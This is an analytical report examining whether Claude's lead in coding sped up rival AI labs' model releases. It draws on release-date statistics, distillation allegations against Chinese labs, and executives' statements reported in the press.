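The benchmark's maintainers ran their own test that month, using the same simple agent and prompt for every model. In the results Willison reproduces, Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%. Among the Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 scored 75.8% and GLM-5 tied with GPT-5.2 at 72.8%.

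Zhipu also copied Anthropic's practice of selling coding assistance by subscription. Hugging Face calls the GLM Coding Plan Zhipu's answer to Claude Code. In February, Zhipu raised the plan's price by 30%, citing strong demand. Through the API, GLM-5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.6.

With V3.1 in August 2025, DeepSeek began accepting requests in Anthropic's API format, so developers could switch software written for Claude to DeepSeek without rewriting it. Anthropic didn't tighten its ban on Chinese-owned customers until September, so the tighter ban can't have prompted the change. But the ban left Chinese programmers who wanted Claude looking for a substitute, and a compatible model was easy to adopt.

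This evidence shows whom the labs wanted to match, but it doesn't explain the timing of their releases. Any developer would compare its model with the top scorer and want it to work with popular tools. The labs also targeted products other than Claude. Recode China AI presents Qwen 3.5 mainly as a challenge to Gemini 3, on price and on the ability to handle images as well as text. When DeepSeek updated its V4 models in the summer of 2026, it adapted them specifically for OpenAI's Codex.

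### Claude as a source of training data

Anthropic's allegations concern distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions. Anthropic prohibits others from doing it with Claude, and it doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

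| Accused lab | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main capabilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had used Claude Fable to help develop Kimi K3. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) notes that some experts doubted Fable could be the main source, because the two launches were so close together. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, and Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 for much of that time, so the public could use it for only about 18 days before K3's release. That might be long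 enough to gather data for a final round of post-training, but it can hardly explain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Earlier Claude models had been available for much longer.

The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* cites an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, in which Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is suggestive, but a model can also learn to do this from Claude's answers on the web.

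The accused companies said little publicly. Moonshot hadn't responded to the White House by 23 July, and Alibaba hadn't answered the state-run Global Times by the time Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. The Chinese government has called such claims baseless and credits domestic research. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several researchers outside the companies saw no evidence for the claim about K3, and that some cited its technical innovations.

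Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells a competing product and uses the episode to argue for chip export controls. Still, something of the kind probably happened. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress on 12 February.

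If the allegations are broadly true, Claude could have helped these labs release sooner without increasing rivalry. A lab training a coding agent needs thousands of programming tasks, good solutions to learn from and a way to grade attempts. Suppose collecting these takes 40 days and the training itself takes 20. If a stronger model can supply them in 10 days, post-training takes 30 days instead of 60. The lab can then release a month earlier without cutting any safety testing, even if it has no competitors.

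In that case Anthropic, as the leader, would have helped speed up releases by selling access to a good model that made followers' work easier, not by racing. OpenAI's models could have served the same purpose.

The release dates show little sign that this saved time. Moonshot, which allegedly made millions of requests, kept to the same three-month schedule. The labs may have used what they learned to improve each model rather than to finish it sooner.

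The most direct evidence of a reaction to Claude is in Anthropic's account of MiniMax. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This would be much faster than any response in the release tables, but it was a change in MiniMax's source of data, and no one has shown that MiniMax also changed its launch date.

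### How much the Chinese labs add to the case

Chinese labs compete mainly with one another in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. Reuters reports that Zhipu earns most of its revenue there. Zhipu's GLM-5 replaced Kimi K2.5 as the top open model on Artificial Analysis's index about two weeks after K2.5 came out. By July, Leiphone's *国产 Coding 争霸赛* was ranking domestic coding models, with MiniMax first and DeepSeek the best value. Claude is a more important competitor for these companies abroad, where Moonshot's API revenue reportedly quadrupled between November 2025 and February 2026.

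Most of the leading Chinese models also have open weights, so anyone can download and modify them. Developers can build on each other's work instead of repeating it. Zhipu used DeepSeek's method for processing long texts efficiently in GLM-5, and the American company Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5. Each of these models adds a release to the pooled timeline without requiring any lab to hurry.

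The overall pace of releases also rises as more companies start releasing models, even if no single lab speeds up. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the tech industry joining the race. Tencent released two generations of its Hy models within two months in the summer of 2026.

Chinese labs' distance from the frontier weakens the case further, at least for 2025. In Epoch AI's data, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by less than four. A lab that far behind is still trying to match an earlier Claude model when a new one comes out. The gap later narrowed, and in October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53.

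The Chinese labs' releases are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic intensified the race. The labs studied Claude closely and probably learned from its outputs, but DeepSeek didn't speed up overall, and the evidence that the others did is limited. Even without Claude, the Lunar New Year holiday, competition with each other and the long wait for DeepSeek V4 would have given them reasons to launch in February 2026.

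## Whether the timing follows Claude's lead

The release dates only partly follow Claude's lead. OpenAI sped up most clearly in December 2025, weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, as we would expect if the claim about Anthropic were true. But rivals were probably speeding up before Claude's coding lead began in June 2024, and the labs furthest behind Claude show no consistent response to its lead. After individual Claude launches, rivals released their next models about as soon as we would expect by chance.

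### What each explanation predicts

| Question | If Claude's lead drove the pace | If the causes were industry-wide |
|---|---|---|
| When did intervals shorten? | After June 2024, and more as the lead grew | Before June 2024 as well |
| In which products? | Coding more than images or video | All of them |
| At which labs? | Most at those furthest behind Claude | Most labs, including Anthropic |
| What follows a Claude launch? | Rivals' next releases come early | Nothing unusual |

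Timing is a better test of Claude's influence than whether lagging labs sped up. A lab that is far behind has the strongest reason to hurry but may have nothing worth releasing, so its slowness is only weak evidence against Claude's influence. The timing test has to allow for delay, since a lab that began work on a rival model in June 2024 might not have released it until the end of the year. The explanations can also both be true, with Claude adding pressure to a trend that was already under way.

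### Before and after June 2024

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 464 days after GPT-4. The table compares the main releases by OpenAI, Google and Meta in those 464 days with those in the next 464, and splits the first period at the start of 2024. The 2023 dates for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI. The table leaves out xAI, whose dated record starts too late.

| Period | Days | OpenAI | Google | Meta | One release every |
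|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After GPT-4, to 31 December 2023 | 293 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 73 days |
| 1 January to 19 June 2024 | 171 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 43 days |
| 20 June 2024 to 26 September 2025 | 464 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 23 days |

The three labs' combined pace rose by about 70% before Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by about 85% after it. The earlier rise could easily be luck: if eight releases fell at random across the first 464 days, four or more would land in the last 171 about a third of the time. The later rise, from 8 releases to 20, would happen less than 2% of the time if the pace hadn't changed. However, seven of Google's eleven releases kept an existing version number. Without those, the rise is from 8 to 13, which would happen by chance about 19% of the time.

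The later rise also didn't start in June. For almost twelve weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only main release from the three labs was Meta's Llama 3.1. Fourteen of the 20 releases came between 5 December 2024 and 17 June 2025. That delay would fit labs needing half a year to respond to Claude, but the burst of releases that winter could also be a response to OpenAI, which released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since their release, compared with 6 a year for models without this kind of reasoning.

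Releases also show little sign of acceleration during the months when Claude's coding lead was best documented. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the major labs released about 20 new models a month from November 2025 to August 2026, with a flat trend. This count is broad enough to include many small models, so the few flagship releases could have sped up without changing it much.

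### Which labs sped up

The investment firm ARK, whose pooled medians rose in 2025, also calculated medians for each lab. In its figures, OpenAI's median interval between releases fell every year, but by less each time.

| Lab | What the counts show | Which explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ARK: down about 50% from 2023 to 2024, then 31%, then 16% | Industry-wide causes in 2024, either one later |
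| xAI | ARK: barely changed | Neither |
| Meta | ARK: longer | Neither |
| Google | SwiftAlerts: flat through 2025, then more releases in spring 2026 | Claude's lead, if the count is right |
| Anthropic | ARK: longer in 2024, the year it took the lead | Neither |

OpenAI's largest fall in release interval is the hardest to attribute to Claude. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ended an interval of 189 days, down from 237. The next interval was 122 days and ended with o1-preview in September, but OpenAI had very probably started work on that model before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June. If Claude's growing lead had been the main pressure, the falls should have become larger in 2025 and 2026, but they became smaller. However, a lab that has already cut its interval from eight months to two has less left to cut, so smaller percentage falls don't rule out constant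 pressure.

Segreto's averages, like the dated flagship releases, show that OpenAI sped up in both years, but by less in 2026. His figures fall by 50% in 2025 and 33% in 2026, compared with 44% and 23% for the flagship releases. He and ARK disagree about the size of the change in 2025, which matters most here because it was the first full year of Claude's lead. ARK's 31% makes 2025 look like the continuation of an older trend. Segreto's 50% would fit a response to Claude much better, but he gives no lab-level figure for 2023, so his series can't show whether OpenAI was already speeding up at that rate.

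Anthropic doesn't fit either explanation well, because it took the coding lead without clearly releasing models faster. It released the first Claude on 14 March 2023, Claude 2 on 11 July and Claude 2.1 on 21 November, at intervals of 119 and 133 days. The three intervals that ended in 2024 were 104, 108 and 124 days, so by these dates Anthropic sped up very slightly. Counting the smaller Claude Instant, released in August 2023, splits the 133 days into 29 and 104 and makes the 2023 median 104 days, compared with 108 in 2024. A similar choice about which models to count could explain why ARK finds that Anthropic slowed down.

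Anthropic wasn't releasing models at a fast pace in 2024, so any pressure it put on rivals that year came from Claude's quality. Anthropic then sped up more than OpenAI did, by both Segreto's count and SwiftAlerts'. That would be odd if Claude's lead had mainly made its followers hurry. Industry-wide causes don't explain the pattern well either, because SwiftAlerts finds a rising pace at only two of the five labs it covers.

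The sprint that SwiftAlerts describes at Google came soon after Claude Code's most popular months, but Epoch AI's release dates show little sign of it. They include only one main Gemini release in the second quarter of 2026, and Google's short intervals between releases began in July. Google may still have been responding to Claude, but if Opus 4.5 prompted the response, it would have taken at least seven months.

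#### The labs furthest behind

Meta and xAI should have reacted most strongly if being behind Claude makes a lab hurry. Meta did release faster for a while. Llama 3 came out in April 2024, 275 days after the previous release, and the next three Llama releases followed at intervals of 96, 63 and 73 days. Llama 4 then took 120 days, and Muse Spark took another 368. That last interval is the longest in the record for any of these labs, and it came in the year when Claude's coding lead became widely accepted.

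ARK's data stop too early to include xAI's faster releases in the summer of 2026, just after it launched its first coding agent. Those releases are good evidence that a lab behind in coding can speed up once it decides to compete. But xAI then slowed down while still behind, even though Elon Musk wanted to catch up. In November, Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Grok 4.8 had finished pre-training and was in reinforcement learning, with a limited rollout planned for that week and no date for a general release. By then, xAI had gone more than seven weeks without releasing a new language model. Musk predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months".

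How far behind a lab is also depends on the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the usual formula for such ratings, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means winning about 53% of head-to-head votes. On Arena alone, OpenAI would seem to have the most reason to hurry. Arena covers all kinds of questions, so it is a poor guide to who was behind in coding, but its ratings do show that all four labs had close rivals other than Anthropic.

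### How much could be luck

Most of these averages rest on fewer than ten intervals. Segreto's 52 days for OpenAI in 2025 implies about seven. Suppose OpenAI releases models at random around a steady average pace, so that a release is equally likely tomorrow whether the last one was yesterday or two months ago. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Under it, the observed mean of *n* intervals, multiplied by 2*n* and divided by the true mean, follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. For seven intervals, that quantity falls between 5.63 and 26.12 in 95% of cases, so:

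lowest plausible true mean = 14 × 52 ÷ 26.12 = 28 days

highest plausible true mean = 14 × 52 ÷ 5.63 = 129 days

The same calculation gives a range of 47 to 378 days for Segreto's 2024 figure, if it is based on four intervals, and 18 to 95 days for 2026, if it is based on six. All three ranges overlap. If the pace had not changed, a fall as large as the one from 103 days to 52 would occur about one time in eight, and one as large as the full fall from 103 days to 35 would occur slightly less than one time in twenty.

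Assuming random timing overstates the uncertainty, though. Labs plan their releases, and training and testing take time, so very short and very long intervals are rarer than they would be by chance. If the timing were random, the standard deviation of the intervals would be about as large as their mean. OpenAI's seven flagship intervals since GPT-5.1 were 29, 56, 28, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days, with a mean of 53 days and a standard deviation of only 20. With that standard deviation, the plausible range for the true mean narrows to 35–71 days.

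This makes OpenAI's acceleration in December 2025 more convincing than Segreto's yearly averages alone would. The four intervals before it were 84, 48, 113 and 97 days. There are 330 ways to choose four of these eleven intervals, and only 10 give a total as high as those four, so shuffling the intervals at random would produce a change this large about 3% of the time. The real probability is higher, because nobody would have picked December 2025 as the dividing line without first seeing that releases came faster afterwards.

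The change began 17 days after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, which is the best match in the record between Claude's lead and a rival's pace. But Google had released Gemini 3 Pro six days before Opus 4.5 and taken first place on Epoch AI's capability index, so release dates can't separate the two possible causes. First place on that index also passed from one lab to another 12 times up to November 2026, by Globaia's count. OpenAI's releases were slowing again by the summer of 2026, even though Claude Fable 5 led the index then and was popular with programmers.

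### Whether rivals launch soon after Claude does

The table gives each rival's reaction lag, which is the number of days from an Anthropic release to the rival's next counted release. It covers the twelve models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.1, that were Anthropic's most capable when they came out. Flagships and leading coding models count for OpenAI and xAI, and any main Gemini release counts for Google.

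| Claude release | Date | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 | 96 | – |
| 3.5 Sonnet, updated | 22 October 2024 | 44 | 50 | – |
| 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 3 | 35 | 135 |
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 77 | 14 | 48 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 2 | 51 | 23 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 44 | 50 | 51 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 17 | 23 | 85 |
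| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 7 | 33 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 54 | 41 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 30 | 42 | 29 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

A lab that releases often will sometimes launch just after a rival by chance, so some of these short lags may be coincidences rather than replies. If a lab releases a model every 49 days on average, at random times, it has about a 2% chance of launching on any given day and a 13% chance of launching within any given week. Twelve Claude releases and three such rivals make 36 pairs, so chance alone would produce about five launches within a week after a Claude release and 0.7 on the same day.

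The table has 34 pairs, because xAI's dated releases start in December 2024. Six pairs have a launch within a week, counting the day of the Claude release as the first day. Given how often each lab released models, chance would produce 4.7 such launches on average, and six or more about a third of the time. The only same-day launch was OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6.

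OpenAI made four of the six quick launches, when chance would give it fewer than two. Four or more would happen by chance about 7% of the time, or about 3% if the window is extended by a day to include GPT-5.5. This is suggestive, but with three labs to check, it isn't surprising for one to stand out this much.

#### Rivals' launches before Claude's

If rivals react to Claude, the time from a Claude launch to a rival's next release (the reaction lag) should be shorter than the time since that rival's previous release. The next table gives the average of each, along with the average wait for the rival's next release from a random date in the same period. That wait is more than half the average gap between releases, because a random date is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. For gaps of *g* days, it equals the sum of *g*² divided by twice the sum of *g*.

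| Average days | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the rival's last release to Claude's | 37 | 24 | 35 |
| From Claude's release to the rival's next | 29 | 39 | 45 |
| From a random date to the rival's next | 32 | 32 | 40 |

OpenAI's average lag is three days shorter than expected by chance, while Google's and xAI's are longer. OpenAI is also the only rival whose releases came closer after Claude releases than before them. Across all three rivals, seven releases came in the six days before a Claude launch and five in the six days after. One could use the same dates to argue that Anthropic follows its rivals. OpenAI, Google and xAI all released new models in the six days before Claude Opus 4.5, the release with the strongest claim to have changed the market.

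Even when OpenAI launched a model soon after Anthropic did, it is unclear which company was reacting to the other. GPT-5 came out two days after Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5 in two days, so the Opus 4.1 release could have affected only GPT-5's launch date. Anthropic could just as easily have released Opus 4.1 early because it expected GPT-5 that week.

#### Launches on the same day

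Same-day launches are more likely than the simple calculation suggests, because labs prefer certain weekdays. Eleven of the sixteen OpenAI releases in this comparison were on Thursdays, as were five of the twelve Claude releases. Taking weekdays into account roughly doubles the number of same-day launches expected by chance for OpenAI alone, from 0.24 to 0.5. The launch of 5 February 2026 was on a Thursday.

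More launches coincide if the count includes Anthropic's other models and its rivals' smaller ones. Epoch AI's table gives the same date for OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models and Claude Opus 4.1, and for Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's list of releases puts GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. That makes four same-day launches, but the wider count also raises the number expected by chance. If each of three rivals releases a model every 30 days, the 20 dates on which Anthropic has released a Claude model since June 2024 would produce two coincidences on average, and four or more about 14% of the time.

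Some apparent coincidences involve wider access to existing models rather than new releases. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* notes that Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5 on the day OpenAI began the wider rollout of GPT-6. OpenAI had first released the GPT-6 models two weeks earlier.

Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a short lag can be misleading. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's general release one day after Claude Fable 5.2 came out, going by the date in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). But the limited preview described in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) had begun in late October, before Fable 5.2 was publicly available. At most, Google chose the day of the wider release in response to Fable 5.2.

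Rivals also launch in clusters that include no new Claude model. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3, all released in July 2026. The nearest Claude release was the mid-priced Sonnet 5, eight days before the first of the four.

Reaction lags work best for detecting changes of launch date. They are poor at detecting a lab that spends months building a better model because Claude is ahead, since Anthropic has usually released another Claude by the time that model comes out, and the lag is then measured from the newer release. GPT-5.6, for example, was OpenAI's next release after both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Anthropic's main releases have come every 24 days on average since June 2026, so nearly anything a rival launches now will follow some Claude model by less than a month. The lags are therefore good evidence that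 rivals don't routinely time their launches to follow Claude's, but they are weak evidence of whether Claude's lead made rivals work faster.

### Image and video models

Image and video generators could serve as a control group. Claude's lead was in code, so it gave rivals no direct reason to release image models sooner, whereas more money, more chips or better training methods could speed up releases of both kinds of model. In principle, one could measure how much the time between a lab's coding releases shortened after June 2024, then subtract how much the time between its image releases shortened, to find the part specific to coding.

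OpenAI's image models allow a rough version of this comparison. OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023, image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025 and GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025. The interval fell from about 17 months to 9, or by 47%. OpenAI's flagship language models sped up by a similar 44% between 2024 and 2025, which leaves almost none of their speedup to attribute to Claude. The faster pace of image releases seems to have continued, since OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026 and the version number suggests that it had released other image models since 1.5.

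That result only slightly favours industry-wide causes, because it compares just two intervals. If release timing were random, the second interval would be this much shorter about a third of the time.

OpenAI's video releases are more consistent with Claude's influence. OpenAI opened Sora to the public in December 2024, released Sora 2 in September 2025, and shut Sora down in 2026 to free computing power. If OpenAI moved resources from video to code because of Claude, Anthropic would be partly responsible for the gap between coding and video releases. But OpenAI could have made the same choice simply because companies were paying far more for coding tools.

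Even a full set of release dates would not show whether the timing follows Claude's lead. Releases of coding models could speed up more than releases of image models because Claude led in coding, because coding earned more, or because software tests make it easy to grade a model's work during reinforcement learning, and each of these would produce the same pattern.

Similar acceleration in coding models and in image and video generators wouldn't rule out Anthropic's influence either. OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, a general model that also writes code, so pressure to improve the model could bring forward its image features. A company that reorganises itself to release coding models faster may also release everything else faster. And developers of image and video generators compete with one another, which could speed up their releases whatever happens in coding.

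## What rivals said they were reacting to

In 2026, senior people at OpenAI, Google and xAI all said their companies had fallen behind in coding, and according to reports from inside OpenAI and Google, Anthropic was the company to catch. These statements are good evidence that Claude changed what its rivals worked on, but much weaker evidence that it made them release models sooner. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the clearest promise to bring releases forward, but he did so in January 2025 in response to DeepSeek.

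| Date | Speaker | Rival | How it became public | What the speaker announced or described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | DeepSeek | Public post | Earlier releases |
| December 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Mainly Google | Leaked memo | Delays to other projects so staff could improve ChatGPT |
| March 2026 | Fidji Simo, OpenAI | Anthropic | Leaked staff meeting | A focus on coding and business customers |
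| March 2026 | Elon Musk, xAI | "Our competitors" | Conference | Catching up in coding by mid-2026 |
| April 2026 | Sergey Brin, Google | Anthropic, according to press reports | Leaked memo | Better coding agents |
| Spring 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Anthropic, named by the interviewer | Published interview | A push on coding since mid-2025 |

### OpenAI's "wake-up call"

In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's recent gains should be a "wake-up call". According to Quartz's *OpenAI is refocusing on coding tools and enterprise customers*, she also warned staff not to let "side quests" distract them and said the company was acting as if it faced a "code red". Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were already deciding which projects to cut. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy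 to focus on coding tools* cites Anthropic's rise as the immediate trigger for the shift to coding tools.

Most of this coverage goes back to one leak. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Pivoting to a Focus on Business and Productivity Only* reports that details of the meeting leaked to the *Wall Street Journal*. Quartz and The Decoder relied on the *Journal*'s report, as did *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (Arámburo, 2026), which adds that OpenAI declined to comment. CNBC provides some independent support because it reviewed a partial transcript, which the newsletter AI Central quotes on "side quests" and on OpenAI "orienting aggressively" toward productivity. The change of strategy is therefore well supported, but the remark about Anthropic comes from the *Journal*.

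That spring, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked Brockman what Anthropic had seen that put it ahead and whether OpenAI could catch up. Brockman answered that OpenAI's models had excelled in programming competitions but had never been exposed to a real, messy codebase, and that OpenAI was behind on this. He said the company got "very serious" about the problem around the middle of 2025. A team looked for the gaps, gathered training data and built environments in which a model could practise ordinary software engineering. By the time of the interview, he considered OpenAI "caught up".

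Brockman's statement is the best evidence that Claude influenced OpenAI's coding models, because he spoke under his own name and described work on the models themselves. The timing also fits, since Claude was many programmers' favourite in mid-2025 and OpenAI's coding releases came closer together over the following months. But he never said Anthropic had prompted the work, and he warned against fixating on competitors, because they will have moved on by the time a company reaches where they are now.

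eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) quotes Altman telling *TIME* in August 2026 that OpenAI had made "missteps" in product direction and had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pre-training. If OpenAI had to catch up in pre-training, its reaction to Anthropic may have made releases less frequent, since a new base model takes far longer than a point release. Brockman described a coming base model, code-named Spud, as the result of perhaps two years of research, so OpenAI could not have started that research in response to Claude Code's popularity in early 2026.

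Some of OpenAI's reactions involved no new model. In April, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex’s agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026) described a revamp of Codex as OpenAI "hitting back". The update let Codex work in the background on a user's computer, clicking and typing with its own cursor. It improved the harness rather than the model, so it doesn't appear in any list of model releases.

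### Google's coding team

The evidence of Google's reaction also comes from leaks. The Information reported that Google DeepMind had formed a team to improve Gemini's coding. According to The Decoder, Sebastian Borgeaud, who previously ran pre-training for Gemini, leads the team, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, are directly involved. Brin wrote in a memo that Google must "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", meaning its models' ability to carry out long tasks. Keegan, in *Google DeepMind builds “strike team” to catch up to Anthropic models*, adds that Google's leaders were sounding the alarm after deciding that Claude was better at coding.

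Both articles rely on The Information, so they count as one source. The sentence they quote from Brin's memo mentions a "final sprint" and a gap, but no company. The link to Anthropic comes from the surrounding reporting, which says Google researchers considered Anthropic's tools better. That is believable, since Claude Code was the most widely used coding agent at the time, though Google also had to catch up with Codex.

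Google released models faster from July, and three months is long enough for a new team to affect post-training. But the releases from July to early September were all Flash models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no successor until October. A team working on long, difficult programming tasks would probably help Google's largest models at least as much as its Flash models.

The Decoder reports that, as part of its effort to catch Claude, Google is relying more on models that it trained on its internal code and can't release publicly. Brin also required every Gemini engineer to use internal agents for complex tasks, and Google ranks teams by how much they use its coding tool, Jetski. If those tools make engineers more productive, Google could release models of all kinds sooner, including ones unrelated to that effort.

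### xAI and the purchase of Cursor

At a conference in March 2026, Elon Musk said xAI was "currently behind on coding" but would catch up with and pass its competitors by the middle of the year. The Information reported the remark. It also reported, citing one unnamed person, that xAI was hiring two senior leaders, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, from Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* quotes Musk as saying "behind in coding" instead.

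That same week Musk said xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. The Next Web described Grok's weakness in coding as the immediate cause, but xAI had other problems. Most of its co-founders had left, and it had merged with SpaceX less than six weeks earlier. Musk didn't name Anthropic in the quoted remarks, but xAI staff cited by the *Financial Times* said Grok trailed both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

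Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported in April that some xAI staff used tools such as Claude for coding instead of xAI's own Grok, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. By late August SpaceX had bought Cursor, and OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models because of the purchase.

xAI gives the best match between a stated reaction and a faster pace. Its run of closely spaced coding releases began in July, four months after the Cursor hires. Even so, wanting to enter a valuable market might have been enough to make xAI speed up, and the market had two strong leaders by then.

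### Reactions before Claude Code became popular

OpenAI was worried about its position in coding well before Simo's meeting. In July 2024, a month after Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, Cursor replaced OpenAI's model with Claude as its default. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had helped fund Cursor, and cites a report that Anthropic's revenue from coding grew tenfold in three months.

Another report from The Information, headlined "OpenAI, in Duel With Anthropic, Doubles Down on AI That Writes Software", says competition from Anthropic led OpenAI to put more effort into coding tools. It describes tools for larger programming jobs as still in development, which suggests the report predates the coding agent OpenAI launched in May 2025. If so, OpenAI was already reacting to Anthropic more than nine months before the "wake-up call".

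OpenAI also tried to enter the market through an acquisition. Tech Edition's *OpenAI looked at Cursor before moving to buy Windsurf for US$3B* (2025) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI approached Anysphere, Cursor's maker, in 2024 and again in early 2025. According to ITPro, Anysphere preferred to stay independent, and OpenAI reportedly spoke to more than 20 companies. By April 2025, OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf, another maker of AI coding software, for about $3 billion.

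Those talks became public within two months of Claude Code's launch and may have been partly a response to it. OpenAI also had other reasons to want a coding product, since it first approached Anysphere in 2024, before Claude Code existed. Heise's *OpenAI has apparently bought AI code startup Windsurf* describes the deal as a response to growing competition in programming tools, and lists Anthropic alongside GitHub and Cursor. Of the three, only Anthropic was also competing to build the best underlying model.

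The Windsurf deal then fell through. Fortune (2025) reported in July that the exclusivity period agreed in May had expired, leaving Windsurf free to consider other offers. Google hired its chief executive and part of its team, paying about $2.4 billion for talent and licensing rights, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the recruits would advance its work in "agentic coding". Google was therefore spending heavily on coding agents nine months before the reports of Brin's memo, and had beaten OpenAI to some of Windsurf's staff.

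These deals show that coding was a priority for both companies by mid-2025. They are weak evidence of how often either company planned to release models, since Windsurf's main attractions were its engineers and product.

### The launches of 5 February 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same Thursday, "within minutes of each other" according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). OODA Loop says OpenAI timed its announcement for the "exact same moment" as Anthropic's, but it gives the day as Wednesday, so its account of the timing may also be inexact.

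It seems unlikely that the two launches fell so close together by chance, even if both companies like to launch on Thursdays. One company may have learned of the other's plans and moved its own announcement to match. Both also had advertisements in the Super Bowl that Sunday, which gave them a shared deadline and good reason to want a new model in the news that week. OpenAI used its slot to promote Codex instead of ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) describes the launches as part of a rivalry that was turning into a wider fight over brand, trust and safety.

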